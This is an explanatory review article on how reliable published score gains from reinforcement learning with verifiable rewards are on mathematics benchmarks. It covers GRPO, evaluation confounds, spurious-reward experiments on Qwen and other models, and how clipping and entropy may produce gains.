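# How reliable are reported gains from open reinforcement learning on reasoning?

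## What is being claimed, and how is a gain measured?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks, usually in mathematics or programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which sets out a recipe for training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people would like a response. The recipe replaces the reward model with the checking program.

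In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to a very large model, without first giving it human-written solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Academic groups soon tried the same on smaller models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on roughly 8,000 problems each and reported gains for all ten. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model used throughout this literature, rose from 37.2% to 59.5% across six mathematics tests.

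Papers of this kind usually claim that a model's score went up and that it did so because rewarding correct answers made the model reason better. The higher score alone does not establish that cause. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, got most of the usual rise on one model by assigning rewards at random. AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics, as djbinder documented in the December 2026 LessWrong post "Quantifying the mathocalypse", so the doubt is about how much of a measured gain a given training method caused, rather than whether AI can do difficult mathematics.

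### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute them.

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model samples a group of complete responses, or rollouts. The group had 64 rollouts in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and five in *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent comparison of training methods. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses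 that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. PPO, an older method, needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

In its simplest form, for one question, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

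$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The symbols are:

- $q$ is the question, $G$ the number of rollouts in the group, and $o_i$ the $i$-th rollout.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ for the probability that the model with those parameters gives to rollout $o_i$.
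- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same model as it was when it sampled the rollouts, so $\rho_i$ is the factor by which the update has changed a rollout's probability so far. It starts at 1.
- $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$.
- $A_i$ is the advantage: how far that reward lies above or below the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (std).
- $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range. The function clip returns $\rho_i$ if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits.

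Clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing a probability. Take the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses in its walkthrough. If a rollout has a positive advantage, $J$ grows as the rollout becomes more probable, up to a factor of 1.2, and then stops growing. For a negative advantage, $J$ grows as the probability falls, down to a factor of 0.8. (Clipping also introduces a bias of its own, which matters when the reward carries no information.)

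Published versions differ in detail. The original objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it. In *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio $\rho$ applies to each token separately, and the objective averages over the response's tokens. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer gets the same credit as the correct steps.

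Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for each correct response and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for each wrong one. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with equal weight on each.

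With one correct answer in four, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Otherwise, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a trade-off: some researchers drop the division as a source of bias, but a rare success on a hard question may be the signal the model needs.

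Advantages can be calculated from any rewards, even random ones. If coin tosses set the rewards for a group of four rollouts and two land heads, the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. A smooth training run is therefore no evidence that its rewards carried information.

### What "open" means, and why so much of the work uses Qwen

Models called "open" differ in how much their developers release. For many, it is only the weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and train further. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (OLMo Team, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, released the OLMo 2 weights together with the full training data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. It classes Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as open-weight only. Most open RLVR research starts from models whose training data nobody outside the developer can inspect, and this can be true even when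 a paper publishes all of its own code. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives this problem as a reason for offering a fully open alternative.

The starting model is very often Qwen2.5 or Qwen2.5-Math, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the origins of 21 reasoning models, ten of which were trained with reinforcement learning. All ten descend from the 1.5- or 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, seven of them through a small DeepSeek model built on it.

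Qwen2.5 models appeal to researchers partly because they are strong for their size. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 91.6% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and 55.4% on the harder MATH. Llama-3.1-405B, with nearly sixty times as many parameters, scored 89.0% and 53.8%. Small size also matters because academic groups have little computing power for this kind of training. Zeng and colleagues add that Qwen2.5 models follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the large amount of synthetic text in the training data. Such a model produces enough correct rollouts from the start for GRPO to compare with incorrect ones.

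According to Lambert's May 2025 Interconnects newsletter post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, RLVR shows its largest gains on tests like MATH with Qwen 2.5 models. This makes the models attractive to use in a paper, but results from them are hard to generalize to RLVR as a whole. Shao and colleagues warn against relying on any single default model for this reason.

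### The tests and the measures

Four mathematics tests carry most of the claims. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the sizes of three of them.

| Test | What it contains | Problems | Worth of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 1,319 in the test set | under 0.1 points |
| MATH-500 | competition problems from the larger MATH collection | 500 | 0.2 points |
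| AMC | American Mathematics Competitions | 83 | 1.2 points |
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 30 a year | 3.3 points |

AMC scores from two papers may come from different problem sets, because a test's name does not always determine which problems it contains. Hochlehnert and colleagues use an AMC set with 40 problems, not 83, so one problem changes a score by 2.5 points.

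The basic measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Sampling one answer per problem gives a rough estimate of pass@1. Sampling k answers per problem and averaging their accuracy gives a better estimate, which this literature calls avg@k. Some papers use "pass@1" for the result of a single run, while others use it for an average of 64.

Pass@k looks similar but measures the probability of getting at least one correct response in k samples, according to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). If a test has two problems, one that a model always solves and one that it solves one time in ten, the model's pass@1 is 55%. Its pass@32 is about 98%, because the model will almost certainly solve the second problem at least once in 32 attempts. Training could raise pass@1 to nearly 100% while hardly changing pass@32.

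### What goes into a score

A reported gain is the score after training minus the score that the same study gives the base model, meaning the model from which the reinforcement learning starts. Neither score is a property of the model alone. Each also depends on the prompt, on the sampling settings, and on the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text and passes it on for scoring. Written out:

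$$\text{gain}=S(\text{trained model},\,p_1,\,s_1,\,h_1)-S(\text{base model},\,p_0,\,s_0,\,h_0)$$

Here $S$ is the score, $p$ the prompt, $s$ the sampling settings and $h$ the extractor. The difference isolates the effect of training only if $p$, $s$ and $h$ are the same for both scores, and even then it measures the effect only for that choice of $p$, $s$ and $h$.

The prompt alone can be worth more than a typical gain. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* got its 91.6% on GSM8K with a few-shot prompt, one that shows the model some solved examples before the question. Zeng and colleagues, with their own evaluation set-up, measured the same base model at 65.5% and their trained version at 90.2%. Against their own baseline that is a gain of 24.7 points; against Qwen's figure it is a loss of 1.4. (The gap does not always run this way. For MATH, Qwen's report has the base model at 55.4% on the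 full test, while Zeng and colleagues have it at 63.6% on the 500-problem subset.)

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several RLVR papers with official or standardised ones, concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model that sees no examples with a base model that does. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. That seems right as a minimum. There can be good reasons for unequal prompts, though. The untrained checkpoints in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* cannot reliably follow an instruction to answer a question, so they get eight worked examples while the trained models get none, which favours the baseline.

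Sampling settings include the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The temperature controls how likely the model is to choose a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always chooses the most probable token, which is called "greedy" decoding. Among the ten reinforcement-learning models in the table by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the temperature ranged from 0 to 0.6, the length limit from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of answers per problem from 1 to 64.

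Settings can also differ within one comparison. Zeng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 13.3% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 in a single run, or from four problems to twelve, but the base model decoded greedily and the trained model at temperature 1.0. They also report avg@32 with the same settings for both models, which rose from 8.6% to 24.0%. This 15.4-point gain is more trustworthy than the 26.7-point gain from the single run because it is averaged and the settings match. The figures do not show how much each of these two changes contributed to the smaller gain.

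The extractor is the easiest part of the measurement to overlook, but it can change the reported gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored the same stored outputs with extractors from several public code repositories. In one case, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B in a formatted answer box. Both were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers counted just the second. For the same pair of models, test and prompt, the median gap between the largest and smallest reported gains was 15 points. Lyu's main finding concerns multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models box nearly all the answers that Lyu's own, broader extractor could find, so extractors that read only the box report almost the same gain as the broader one.

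Matching all of these settings still leaves other ways for a gain to mislead:

- The reward may not be the cause. If a random reward produces a similar rise, the checking of answers cannot explain most of it.
- The test problems, or close equivalents, may have been in the base model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall.
- The same settings can suit one model and not the other. A base model that stumbles over an unfamiliar prompt format starts too low, and training then gets the credit for fixing the format.
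- A finished model gives different answers each time it takes a test. On 30 problems, two lucky answers are worth almost 7 points.
- Training involves chance as well, in the order of the data and in the rollouts. A second run of the same recipe yields a different model.
- New methods tend to arrive bundled with a new prompt, verifier or computing budget. Liang and colleagues point out that the gain may then belong to the surrounding set-up and not to the method in the paper's title.
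- The gain may be specific to one family of models or one set of problems.
- Training may make a model show more reliably an ability that it already had, which researchers call elicitation. The gain in pass@1 is then perfectly real, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve anything new.

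## How much do scores rise when the reward is random or wrong?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., mid-2025; revised version at ICML 2026) tested whether checking answers causes the gains by removing the check and keeping the rest of the training. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards.

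### The five rewards

Every run used GRPO on questions from DeepScaleR, an existing set of mathematics problems with known answers. At each step the model answered 64 questions, 16 times each. The headline results come after 300 steps, and a run took about a day on eight GPUs. What changed between runs was the rule for giving a response a reward of 1 instead of 0:

- **Correct answer:** the final answer matches the answer key.
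- **Majority vote:** the final answer matches the model's own most common answer. To find it, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question before training began.
- **Format:** the response contains an answer box with something in it, whether or not the answer is right. Qwen's standard prompt asks for this box.
- **Random:** a coin toss decides, whatever the response contains.
- **Incorrect label:** the final answer matches a wrong majority answer. For this run the researchers kept only the questions on which the majority vote was wrong.

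Shao and colleagues suggest that training on incorrect labels can still reward largely sound reasoning, because many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer. The rule also partly rewards format, since a response must present an answer that the checker can read. Shao and colleagues add in their slides that a few "incorrect" labels are variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor failed to recognise. This run also trained on a different and presumably harder set of questions, so the comparison is imperfect.

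The random reward has none of these complications. Lambert, a co-author, points out on Interconnects that it is the only one of these rewards whose advantages do not depend on what the model writes.

### Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Shao and colleagues report its gains after 300 steps and, in a separate breakdown, its scores after 150.

| Reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) | Score after 300 steps | Score after 150 steps |
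|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Incorrect label | +24.1 | 73.5% | 73.6% |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Format | +13.8 | 63.2% | 71.4% |

The top three runs had made nearly all their gains by step 150. The random-reward run improved more slowly and was still climbing, while the format-reward run lost eight points in the second half of training, so which of these two ranks last depends on when training stops.

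The published figures also changed between versions. The first release in May 2025, which Lambert describes on Interconnects, gave gains of 24.6 points for correct answers, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. An interim version gave 28.8, 16.4 and 21.4. In that version, Shao and colleagues' caption says the results came after 150 steps, which does not fit the later breakdown. The 21.4 is therefore best read as the upper end of a range that starts near 16. Across the first release and the June version, random rewards produced about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain from correct answers, which was always the largest.

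Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one question in each batch of 64 has any rewarded response. At a probability of zero, the score did not change because every advantage is zero.

Chandak and colleagues argue that the base model's score of 49.4% understates what it can do. A higher base score would reduce all five gains by the same amount, but the differences between them would not change.

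The AMC curves look similar, but the June version's sentence on AMC gains repeats the MATH-500 numbers, evidently by mistake. On AIME 2024, scores rose 15.3 points with rewards for correct answers, 10.3 with the format reward, and 10.2 each with incorrect and random rewards.

The pattern changed on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any model in the study. Rewarding correct answers clearly worked best there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The researchers warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing on such a small test, even with eight answers per problem. They think the new problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), so a spurious reward has less to bring out. Wu and colleagues suspect instead that the older tests had leaked into Qwen's training data.

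### Results for Llama, OLMo2 and other models

Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on eight more models. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers. The four other rewards, and a run that used a single training example, changed its score by between −6.4 and +0.4 points. Even the majority-vote reward failed to raise the score much, perhaps because the most common answer from a model that is right 9% of the time will usually be wrong.

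Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by about seven points, as did rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Training with format, random or incorrect rewards, or on a single example, lowered the score by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general model without the Math version's extra mathematical training, still behaved more like the Math version. It started at 41.6% and gained between 13.2 and 34.4 points from the same six training signals. Random rewards were the least reliable on these general Qwen models and brought no benefit on AIME. For two Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, scores barely changed under any of the rewards tested, including rewards for correct answers. The researchers attributed this to saturation.

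*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a later study with many more runs, also found that random rewards do not reliably help other models. It tested checkpoints from successive stages of pretraining. At each of the seven later checkpoints in one series, both runs that rewarded correct answers raised the score. Across these checkpoints, random rewards raised the score in 23 of 56 runs and lowered it in 32.

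### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues read Qwen2.5-Math's answers to find out what it has that the other models lack. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code. They call this code reasoning. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, followed by "output: 10.816653826391969" as if a computer had run it. This invented output was correct to the last digit, and the model went on to give the correct answer, 3√13.

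Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. (One table in the June version gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Other models either wrote no code or did worse when they wrote it. The last column of the table below shows the effect of making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

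| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change with the Python prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | none | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | none | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
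| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | – | 3.0% | +10.0 |

The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code reasoning rose to around 90% within 15 training steps under most of the rewards. Under random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. When the reward was for correct answers, the share rose at first and then fell to 47% by step 150, lower than before training.

The researchers then sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before and after training. Problems on which it switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain, averaged over the five rewards. The share for each reward, calculated from the problem counts in the same breakdown, ranged from 25% for correct answers to 82% for random rewards, with 50% for majority votes, 59% for incorrect labels and 75% for the format reward.

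After 150 steps with random rewards, the model's code answers were right 61.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as before training. It was using code reasoning more often but had not become better at it. In the run with correct answers, accuracy also rose by 8.5 points on problems where the model used code both before and after training, and by 60 points where it used words both times. Shao and colleagues interpret the later return to words as a sign that correct rewards teach the model something real. The breakdown fits that interpretation but cannot establish it, because the model itself determined which problems it answered in words.

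### Does code reasoning cause the gain?

Something else could be raising both code use and accuracy, so Shao and colleagues also changed code use directly. The Python prompt is the cleanest of these tests because it involves no training. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about the level reached after 150 steps of training with random rewards. More code use is therefore enough to produce a gain of that size in this model, but not to reach the 70.8% reported for random rewards after 300 steps or the 78.5% for rewards based on correct answers.

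A second test rewarded any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, more than 99% of the model's answers used code, and the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores rose at least as much as they had with the prompt. Other models improved little.

The third test went the other way. The researchers combined existing rewards with a ban on code, so that a response earned its reward only if it also did not contain the word "python". The results differed by reward:

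- The format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B at all.
- Incorrect labels produced the same gain on MATH-500 as before, and a smaller one on AMC and AIME.
- Correct answers still produced gains.
- OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes a lot of code and does it badly, had got worse under the plain format and incorrect rewards. With the ban it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points.

Code reasoning seems necessary for the format gain but unnecessary for most of the gain from incorrect labels. No published run combines random rewards with a ban on code. Such a run would be hard to interpret, because a reward that is never given to code responses is not random. The evidence that code use causes the gain from random rewards is therefore indirect. Random rewards increase code use, and increasing code use by other means raises the score.

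Training can also strengthen habits other than writing code. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and when the researchers gave a reward of 1 to every response in which no string appeared more than ten times, MATH-500 and AMC scores rose for both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math but hardly or not at all for the other models. Changing the prompt can also raise scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting "lorem ipsum" placeholder text before the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points with no training. Not every meaningless prompt does this, but the result suggests that the standard prompt leaves a good deal of the model's ability unused.

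Some of the results have little to do with code. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote no code before training, yet every reward except the random one clearly improved it. In the random-reward run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 33 problems in words rather than code both before and after training, and it got 15 of them right before and 31 after. None of these tests explains why a reward that carries no information should increase code use. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, lists two rival explanations and treats the question as open.

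Whether the model writes code also depends on how a question is worded. When Shao and colleagues changed the number in a test problem that asks for 999 in base six, the model still wrote code, but it answered in words when they retold the problem as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5. They show only a few such examples. They conjecture that the model saw many problems with code solutions in pretraining and writes code when a question resembles those.

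### One-example and test-time training on other models

If Qwen models improve under almost any reward, other methods that need little supervision may have succeeded because of the model used. Shao and colleagues tested two of these methods on all ten of their models.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduced a method that trains a model repeatedly on a single problem with its correct answer. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the test problems themselves without using their correct answers. The model answers each problem many times, and every response that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1. The majority labels change as the model changes, whereas those in the main comparison stay fixed.

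Both methods worked well on Qwen models but mostly failed on Llama and OLMo2 models. One-example training added 26.0 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, close to the 29.1 points gained from training on the full data set. It lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and did not raise that of OLMo2-7B.

These replications are not quite fair to the original methods. Shao and colleagues used the same training example for every model, though the original work says that different models may need different ones. They also left out a term in the training objective that rewards varied output, which the original work found helpful. Their version reached 54.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, while the model released with the original paper scored 71.2% when they evaluated it. Since their version scored 16 points lower even on a Qwen model, the set-up may also explain some of the failures on Llama and OLMo2.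 For TTRL, they kept the original settings because they lacked the resources to tune them for each new model. The results show that neither method carries over to other models without adjustment, but they don't show that the methods would fail with it.

### A spurious reward as a control

Besides warning against relying on one model, Shao and colleagues advised researchers to compare new methods with simple baselines such as format and random rewards. In the summary of the ICML version, they more explicitly recommend spurious-reward baselines as "diagnostic controls". Such a baseline works like a placebo in a drug trial. A run with random rewards has the same data, algorithm and number of updates as the real one, so any gains cannot come from information in the reward.

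In their figures, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained by far the most from training with correct rewards, but the correctness of the rewards made the least difference for it. Its score rose 29.1 points with correct rewards, compared with 15.5 for OLMo2-7B and about 7 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at least 15.1 for OLMo2-7B and at least 9.3 for the Llama model.

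Subtracting the gain from random rewards gives only a rough estimate of what correct rewards add. The two kinds of reward change the model differently, as the fall in code use shows, and a model already near 80% has less room for correct answers to raise its score. The control also has to run for as long as the real training, because random rewards act slowly. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they had little effect for the first 100 steps. One control run is not enough, since GRPO with random rewards can raise or lower a model's score considerably, as Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found.

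At least one large open project, *Olmo 3*, has trained a model with random rewards as a control. The run improved none of the benchmarks, which *Olmo 3* interprets as a sign that the test problems had not leaked into the training data. But OLMo2-7B did not gain from random rewards either, and a flat score may only mean that the model had no useful behavior for the training to strengthen. The result is better evidence that the gains *Olmo 3* reports with real rewards did not come from the training procedure alone.

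## Why can a reward without information raise a score?

Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so it penalises answers with below-average rewards. When a model is usually right, most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of the penalised ones. The gains therefore can't be explained by most of the rewards going to correct answers.

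### What a zero average rules out

When coin tosses set the rewards, every rollout in a group has the same chance of being rewarded. The group's advantages always add up to zero, so each rollout's advantage averages zero over many tosses. Without clipping, a rollout's contribution to the update is its advantage times the direction that makes it more probable. Since the advantage doesn't depend on the rollout, this contribution also averages zero. With fair coins, for example, swapping heads and tails reverses every advantage, and the swapped tosses are just as likely as the original ones, so the updates cancel on average.

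Biasing a coin-flip reward does not create a training signal. *Checking the Checkers* describes a faulty checker by two error rates, the share of wrong answers it rewards and the share of right answers it rejects. The training signal is proportional to J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. A coin that rewards any response with probability γ rewards a share γ of the wrong answers and rejects a share 1 − γ of the right ones, so J is zero for any γ. An analysis by Rad and colleagues, which the review covers, predicts drift without learning when J is zero, and experiments on code generation support this prediction.

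*Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that the unclipped update is zero on average but varies, and that the amount of variation depends on the model and the training questions. The updates add up to a random walk, so a single run can end far from where it started, in either direction.

Random updates can change even a model's average behaviour. Suppose a model chooses between two ways of answering with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and an update either multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7 with equal chance. The 0.9 becomes 0.96 or 0.77, so the average probability falls to 0.86 even though the update favours neither direction. Effects like this can raise or lower a score, and they don't inherently favour right answers.

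So a rise in a single run may be luck. A rise in the average over many runs requires either this kind of curvature or some part of the algorithm, possibly clipping, that keeps the updates from averaging to zero.

### How clipping can give noise a direction

Clipping has an effect only after training has changed the model's token probabilities. Shao and colleagues have the model generate 1,024 responses and then train it on them in eight updates. At the first update, every ratio ρ is 1. By the later updates, some tokens have become more or less probable than when the model generated them, so their ratios are no longer 1.

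A positive advantage pushes a token's probability up only while ρ is below 1 + ε, and a negative advantage pushes it down only while ρ is above 1 − ε.

With random rewards, positive and negative advantages balance. Write μ for the average upward contribution, which is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. The average downward contribution is then −μ, and the two combine as follows, where ∇ρ is the direction that makes the token more probable:

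| Where ρ lies | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 − ε | +μ∇ρ | none | +μ∇ρ (up) |
| within the range | +μ∇ρ | −μ∇ρ | zero |
| above 1 + ε | none | −μ∇ρ | −μ∇ρ (down) |

The average update is no longer zero, but so far it only pushes tokens that have moved out of the range back towards it, whether their probabilities rose or fell.

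A token that is likely enough can be pushed up but not down, because no probability can exceed 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.85 and ε = 0.2. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so the downward push never applies. The upward push still applies if the probability falls below 0.68. A token with probability 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so a rise of half a percentage point triggers the downward push.

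With ε = 0.2, the upper clipping limit doesn't affect tokens whose probability is above about 0.83. If random updates raise a likely token from 0.85 to 0.95, clipping doesn't push it back, and the next batch starts from 0.95. But clipping does push an unlikely token back down if random updates raise it from 0.02 to 0.03. Over many batches, the model should do more of what it already does most. On this account, every model has this bias, but it raises the score only if the model's most common habits are good ones, as code reasoning is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

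The derivation shows that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to matter. To test that, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose, as did code use and accuracy. Without clipping, the token probabilities stayed roughly level and accuracy did not reliably improve.

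They removed clipping in three ways. Two made only one update per batch, so ρ was always 1. Accuracy in these runs stayed within a steady range, but they also made an eighth as many updates, which could explain the flat curves on its own. The third switched clipping off in the code and kept all eight updates. Accuracy then varied wildly between seeds, and some runs ended with high scores. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a gain in a single run, and the experiment supports only the narrower claim that clipping made the gains consistent.

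### Other algorithms, and a choice between two equal options

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, used random rewards to test training algorithms. They reasoned that every model has the same expected score under a random reward, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient should produce a flat curve when averaged over seeds.

One study compared four algorithms for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH data. RLOO scores each response against the average of the others in its group and does not clip. REBEL fits changes in the model's log-probabilities to differences in reward between pairs of responses. With both, the model's score stayed flat under random rewards and improved only with correct ones. With PPO and GRPO, which clip, the score changed a good deal under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

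They then studied the question without language models, using a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options, called arms, that pay out rewards. Two arms had the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, showed no such preference.

The bandit result is good evidence for the clipping account because it involves no pretraining, mathematics or test set. Oertell and colleagues blame "heuristics like clipping or normalization" without separating the two. But normalizing by the standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero when the rewards don't depend on the choice, so the derivation above points to clipping.

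Their language-model runs are harder to explain by a bias that strengthens a model's main habits. Such a bias should raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with nearly every seed, since that model's main habit helps its score. One run in which the score fell doesn't refute the explanation, because a large random walk can outweigh a small bias, but it does mean that a few runs aren't enough to measure the bias. The flat RLOO and REBEL curves need similar care, because even an unbiased update changes the model randomly, and the curve stays flat only if those changes are small.

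### Gains with clipping switched off

The most direct challenge comes from Chen, Li and colleagues' *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They used Shao and colleagues' main settings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including the training problems, group size of 16, learning rate and clip range, and ran random-reward training several times with clipping and several times without. Contrary to Shao and colleagues' result, runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while runs with clipping could decline.

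They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and affected about 0.1% on average. From this they calculated that, at these settings, the expected size of the ordinary, unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times that of the correction that clipping makes at the upper limit. They conclude that the correction is too small to be a meaningful training signal.

The bound alone can't rule out clipping as the explanation, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points a different way each time and largely cancels, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of updates. If the clipping correction did this at a seventeenth of the size, it would catch up after about 290 (17²) updates, and a 300-step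 run in the original set-up makes 2,400. This is the best case for clipping, since the ordinary part is at least 17 times larger and clipped tokens surely don't all push in the same direction.

The runs themselves are stronger evidence, and later work supports them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* includes 55 runs in which no token ever left the clipping range. Of the 30 that used only random rewards, five gained more than ten points. This confirms that random rewards can raise a score substantially even when clipping has no effect. However, these runs trained OLMo-2 on simple arithmetic with a much higher learning rate, so they are weak evidence of how Qwen's gains arise.

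It is unclear why two groups with nearly the same settings found opposite effects of clipping. Chen and colleagues used different training software with its own default prompt, and this model's scores depend heavily on the prompt. Results also vary so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

### Does greater certainty raise the score?

If clipping doesn't raise scores directly, it might do so by changing the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible responses. A model with low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time. Chen and colleagues cite two groups, Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, that trained models only to lower their entropy, without checking answers, and reported substantial gains.

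Training could raise a score by sharpening the model's answers, so that it always gives the one it already gives most often. A question it gets right 60% of the time would then be right every time. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, sharpening would reduce its accuracy on that question to zero. The overall score rises if the model's most common answer is correct on enough questions.

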